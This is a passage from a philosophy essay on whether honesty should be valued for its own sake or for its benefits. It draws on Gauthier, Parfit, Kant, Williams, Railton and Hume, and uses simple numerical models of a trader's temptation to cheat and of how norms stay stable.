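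Gauthier revised his view to say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then adds to his example that the disposition had saved the victim's life earlier, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make the victim's life go better, so the revised view still implies that he should die over a coconut.

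Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be useful at the time of acting. That would spare the victim, but it would not answer the knave, because the trader could then break her promise whenever she had nothing more to gain from being trustworthy.

In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier accepts that even acts like this are rational, since they come from a disposition that was in the man's interests, but Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

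Parfit also rejects the argument that Gauthier's theory must be right because people would benefit from believing it. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, people would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

I think Parfit is right that the benefits of a disposition don't automatically justify the acts it produces, but this doesn't show that the trader would be irrational to give a stranger full weight on her last afternoon. If she were merely disposed to be honest, she would be puzzled about why she was giving up the profit. But if she has come to value honesty for its own sake, she has a reason to give it up, as the comparison with the toxin puzzle showed.

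The same reasoning could apply to the man on the island, with a less welcome result. If he had come to value defiance more than his life, handing over the coconut would frustrate what he now wanted most. This would give him a reason to refuse, but one his earlier self, who only wanted to stay free and alive, would have thought disastrous. So a conversion can give someone a new reason to act even if the conversion was a bad one.

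### The shopkeeper's motive

Immanuel Kant would have found honesty motivated by self-interest morally lacking, even if being honest were always in our interest. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. In the modernised text in Higher Philosophy's *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, the shopkeeper may do this to avoid losing customers. They get honest service, but we can't infer that he acts from duty or out of love for them.

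Velleman contrasts the prudent shopkeeper with one who would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, the reluctant shopkeeper's act has moral worth, meaning that it reflects well on his will, but the prudent shopkeeper's act does not.

The prudent shopkeeper is honest because the market happens to reward it, and he would stop if the market changed. The reluctant one is honest because it is right, so it is no accident that his motive leads him to the right act. This difference makes the case for giving him the credit more persuasive, though many readers find it odd to credit a man who wants to cheat.

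Whether people deserve moral credit for being honest is a separate question from how reliably honest they are. If inspectors weighed every bag, a shopkeeper who was honest only out of prudence would never cheat anyone, but he would deserve no more moral credit than before. On Kant's view, holding honesty as a terminal value isn't enough for moral worth either. Someone who deals fairly because they enjoy it for its own sake is acting from inclination, not duty. Kant would also object to a trader who values honesty for its own sake but gives it up for a large enough profit, since he thought duty should prevail over any amount of profit.

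Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, raises a related problem for people who try to justify morality by showing that moral conduct serves everyone's ends, whatever those ends are. Courtesy, for example, takes little effort and makes other people more willing to help. A politician can therefore use it to collect favours that help him ruin his enemies. If courtesy is justified because it serves any end at all, the justification also covers his revenge, so it is not a moral justification.

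We could try to repair the argument by counting only morally acceptable ends. Piper replies that the argument would then depend on the value of those ends rather than the efficiency of the means. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* adds that an act can take on the moral character of its purpose. The politician who collects favours for revenge is acting vengefully, however politely he does it. Similarly, if a trader gave a rich customer full weight for a year to win his trust before swindling him, each honest sale would also be a step in a fraud.

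### One thought too many

If the trader is honest because honesty does good, she avoids the prudent shopkeeper's selfishness, but her customers may still feel that something is missing. Williams made this complaint about moral theories when discussing a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. *Integration and Authority* (Smyth, 2018) traces the case to the philosopher Charles Fried, who thought it would be absurd to make the man flip a coin but felt that his preference for his wife needed justifying. Williams replied that the wife might hope her husband's whole motive would be that she was his wife, and that he would have "one thought too many" if he also thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

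Smyth defends Williams's complaint but finds two mistakes in it. First, Williams concentrates on what the husband thinks during the rescue, but few moral theories require him to think about permissibility at all, and most can recommend that people develop the habit of responding instinctively. Second, Williams seems to object to any theory that explains why the husband does well to save his wife, but there is nothing wrong with wanting such an explanation. Smyth thinks the remaining difficulty is whether the husband can accept the theory's explanation and still see his marriage as he ordinarily does.

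Railton, a consequentialist, judges acts by how much good they do, and he tries to show that someone who does so can still care about another person for their own sake. He describes a devoted husband, John, who says that people should help others when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows the needs of his wife, Anne, better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Another husband, Juan, says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have such relationships, and that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who was in most need.

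Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He wants to lead the life that does the most good, but doesn't try to calculate how much good each action does. He acts for Linda's sake, though he would live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

To show that a person could come to care in this way without deceiving himself, Railton imagines a tennis player who is too obsessed with winning to play well. On a professional's advice, he learns to concentrate on the game itself. He would have given this up if it hadn't improved his play, but it did, and he now also enjoys tennis more for its own sake.

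In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the trouble lies in the conditions that govern the relationship as well as in Juan's motives. Linda may believe that he loves her and still mind that he would leave if he could do more good elsewhere. Railton had observed that nearly all commitments depend on something. Friends drift apart when one moves away, and this doesn't show that they never cared for each other.

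Linda's objection seems to depend on what the condition is. She could accept that Juan would leave her if she turned out to be a murderer. She would have more reason to object if he would leave because a lonelier woman needed a husband more. His love resembles Korsgaard's mink coat, which people value for its own sake but only while it is useful. Such a value is less secure the more easily its condition could fail.

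The trader's customers should therefore want to know what her love of honesty depends on. If she would drop it once it stopped making money, it won't protect the stranger on her last afternoon. If she would drop it only after becoming convinced that honest trade harms people, the stranger is fairly safe, because closing her shop gives her no reason to believe that.

*The Alienation Objection* describes another reply to Williams, that a utilitarian's motive can include concern for particular people. Someone who wants everyone to do well wants Linda to do well, and needn't regard her as a means to a greater total of well-being. This answers the charge that utilitarians care only about an abstract sum, but it doesn't explain why Juan should save Linda before a stranger, whose life matters to a utilitarian in the same way.

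Railton agrees with Parfit that a good disposition can lead to bad acts. Suppose lying would do more good than harm in 2 cases out of 100. Someone who never lies gets those 2 wrong. Someone who calculates each time may spot both, but if she also talks herself into 6 harmful lies, she does worse overall, assuming the mistakes are equally serious. Railton would advise her to become someone who doesn't calculate. He would still say that such a person acts wrongly in the 2 cases where a lie would have been better.

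### When a commitment outlives its point

A moral commitment, like the disposition of the man on the island, can persist after it has stopped being useful. Suppose an invading army orders the trader to report how much grain each family has bought from her, so that it can confiscate what they have left. Her truthful accounts, which had protected her neighbours for twenty years, would now leave them hungry. If she values honesty at 30 and her neighbours' food at 200, she will lie to the soldiers. If she thinks nothing could justify a lie and won't stay silent either, she will hand over the accounts.

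Hume thought that whole ways of life had gone wrong like this. He lists celibacy, fasting, penance, silence and solitude among the "monkish virtues", and says that sensible people reject them because they make nobody richer, more useful or better company. A monk could reply that Hume has begged the question by counting only worldly benefits. Fasting might bring a person closer to God, which is a purpose Hume left out, or it might be good in itself and not need a purpose. But the monk should then be able to say something in favour of fasting other than that he was brought up to do it.

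People who hold a value for its own sake can find it hard to tell whether they are in the monk's position. Evidence that fasting does no good would persuade someone who fasts for his health to stop, but it might not persuade someone who regards fasting as an end. Railton thinks people lose some autonomy if they never examine the commitments they formed in youth under the influence of their family or class, though he doesn't ask them to question everything at once, or all the time. He also suspects that many people avoid this examination because they fear their lives would not stand up to it.

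Terminal values also make compromise harder. Suppose the shopkeepers of a town would gain 50 by opening on Sundays, and the noise would be as bad for the churchgoers as losing 20. Any payment between 20 and 50 would leave both sides better off. If the churchgoers also value the day of rest for its own sake, and losing it would be as bad as losing another 25, the payment has to be between 45 and 50. If they value it at 40 instead, they would need at least 60, which is more than the shopkeepers would gain. And if they treat it as a protected value, an offer of money may make them angrier, as it did the settlers and refugees who rejected any compromise.

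The town would not necessarily be better off if the churchgoers cared less. When they value the day of rest at 40, they would lose 60 from Sunday opening and the shopkeepers would gain only 50, so no bargain could benefit both sides. The waste occurs when the churchgoers would lose less than the shopkeepers would gain but refuse to discuss opening, or when they exaggerate how much they value the day.

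### Whether morality is only a way of coordinating

These losses would be easy to avoid if all moral values were instrumental, as a more sweeping view holds. On this view, moral values are ways for people to coordinate and keep out of each other's way. Moral rules could then change as teenage fashions do, and nobody would lose anything as long as the rules changed slowly enough for people to keep up. Some values must still be terminal, since coordination has to be good for something, but a defender can say that these are people's own interests and that morality only serves them.

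This fits some rules very well. It makes no difference whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, and once the others have settled on a side, nobody gains by choosing the other one. Drivers therefore don't need to value driving on the left for its own sake. The size of a pound is the same kind of rule. Honesty in giving a customer a full pound is different, because a trader who acts like the sensible knave can gain by giving less while everyone else gives full measure.

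Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference* describes Edward McClennen's attempt to bring cooperation closer to coordination. In his model, rational people look for a rule under which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and they resolutely commit to it. If traders thought about honesty like this, they would see themselves as choosing a rule together and would not look for exceptions. But the knave would still ask why he should keep to the rule when fraud would be profitable.

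The coordination view also confuses what morality does for a community with how its members value it. Even if moral rules exist only to help people live together, a community may need its members to value some of them for their own sake, as Williams argued about truthfulness. The view also has trouble explaining obligations to people who have nothing to offer in return. A dying stranger with no friends can't reward the trader for dealing fairly or punish her for cheating, yet most people think she would wrong him by cheating.

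### Holding a norm both ways

Most honest traders presumably value honesty both for its own sake and for the customers it brings. Hume thought the two motives could strengthen each other. He argued that people who care about their reputation get used to seeing their conduct as others do, which keeps their sense of right and wrong alive. They also rely on other people's approval when they are unsure of their own judgement.

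Whether two motives make honesty more stable depends on whether either would be enough alone. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. A new road might take away the trader's future custom, and bitterness or debt might erode her love of honesty. If either motive alone would keep her honest, she will cheat only if both fail, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance. But if future custom is worth 15 to her, honesty is worth 20 and the temptation is 30, she needs both motives. The chance that at least one will fail is 19 in a hundred, so she is less reliable than someone with a single sufficient motive.

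The motives may also fail together. If there is an even chance that losing her customers would make the trader too bitter to care about honesty, the chance that both motives fail is at least one in twenty. And if she has come to think of honesty as something she does for business, crowding out may already have weakened her concern for it. Two motives are therefore safest when they depend on different things and neither has displaced the other. For the same reason, Rawls's truce is safer when the parties also believe in toleration.

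A second motive can help correct a commitment as well as support it. A trader who cares about what honesty does for people will notice when the invading army starts using her accounts to find those people's food. Someone who has stopped caring about results may not. So if a conversion adds a terminal value while keeping the instrumental one, it gives most of the protection against the knave's reasoning, and the commitment is less likely to outlast its purpose than if the terminal value had replaced the instrumental one.

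When the trader's honesty goes from terminal to instrumental, it again depends on her prospects. If she had valued it at 20, she needed a 0.5 chance of staying in business to stay honest, and now she again needs 0.75. The change may also affect other traders. Suppose every trader in town has a δ of 0.6, so that future custom is worth 15 to each. Only those who also value honesty itself at 20 resist a temptation of 30. If enough of them stop valuing honesty for its own sake and start to cheat, customers may become wary of the whole market and buy half as much. Future custom is then worth only 7.5, and the traders who still value honesty at 20 will cheat as well.

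Conversely, if more traders come to value honesty for its own sake and customers respond by buying twice as much, future custom is worth 30, just enough to keep even the purely calculating traders honest. A change in some people's values can therefore make a norm more or less secure for people whose own values have not changed.

This is a danger when the norm is good and an opportunity when it is bad. A man who refused a duel used to lose the respect of his friends, so even men who thought duelling foolish had a reason to fight. But as more men come to see a duel as merely a way of protecting their reputation, fewer of them will despise someone who refuses, and a man who still half believes in the code of honour may then decide to refuse.
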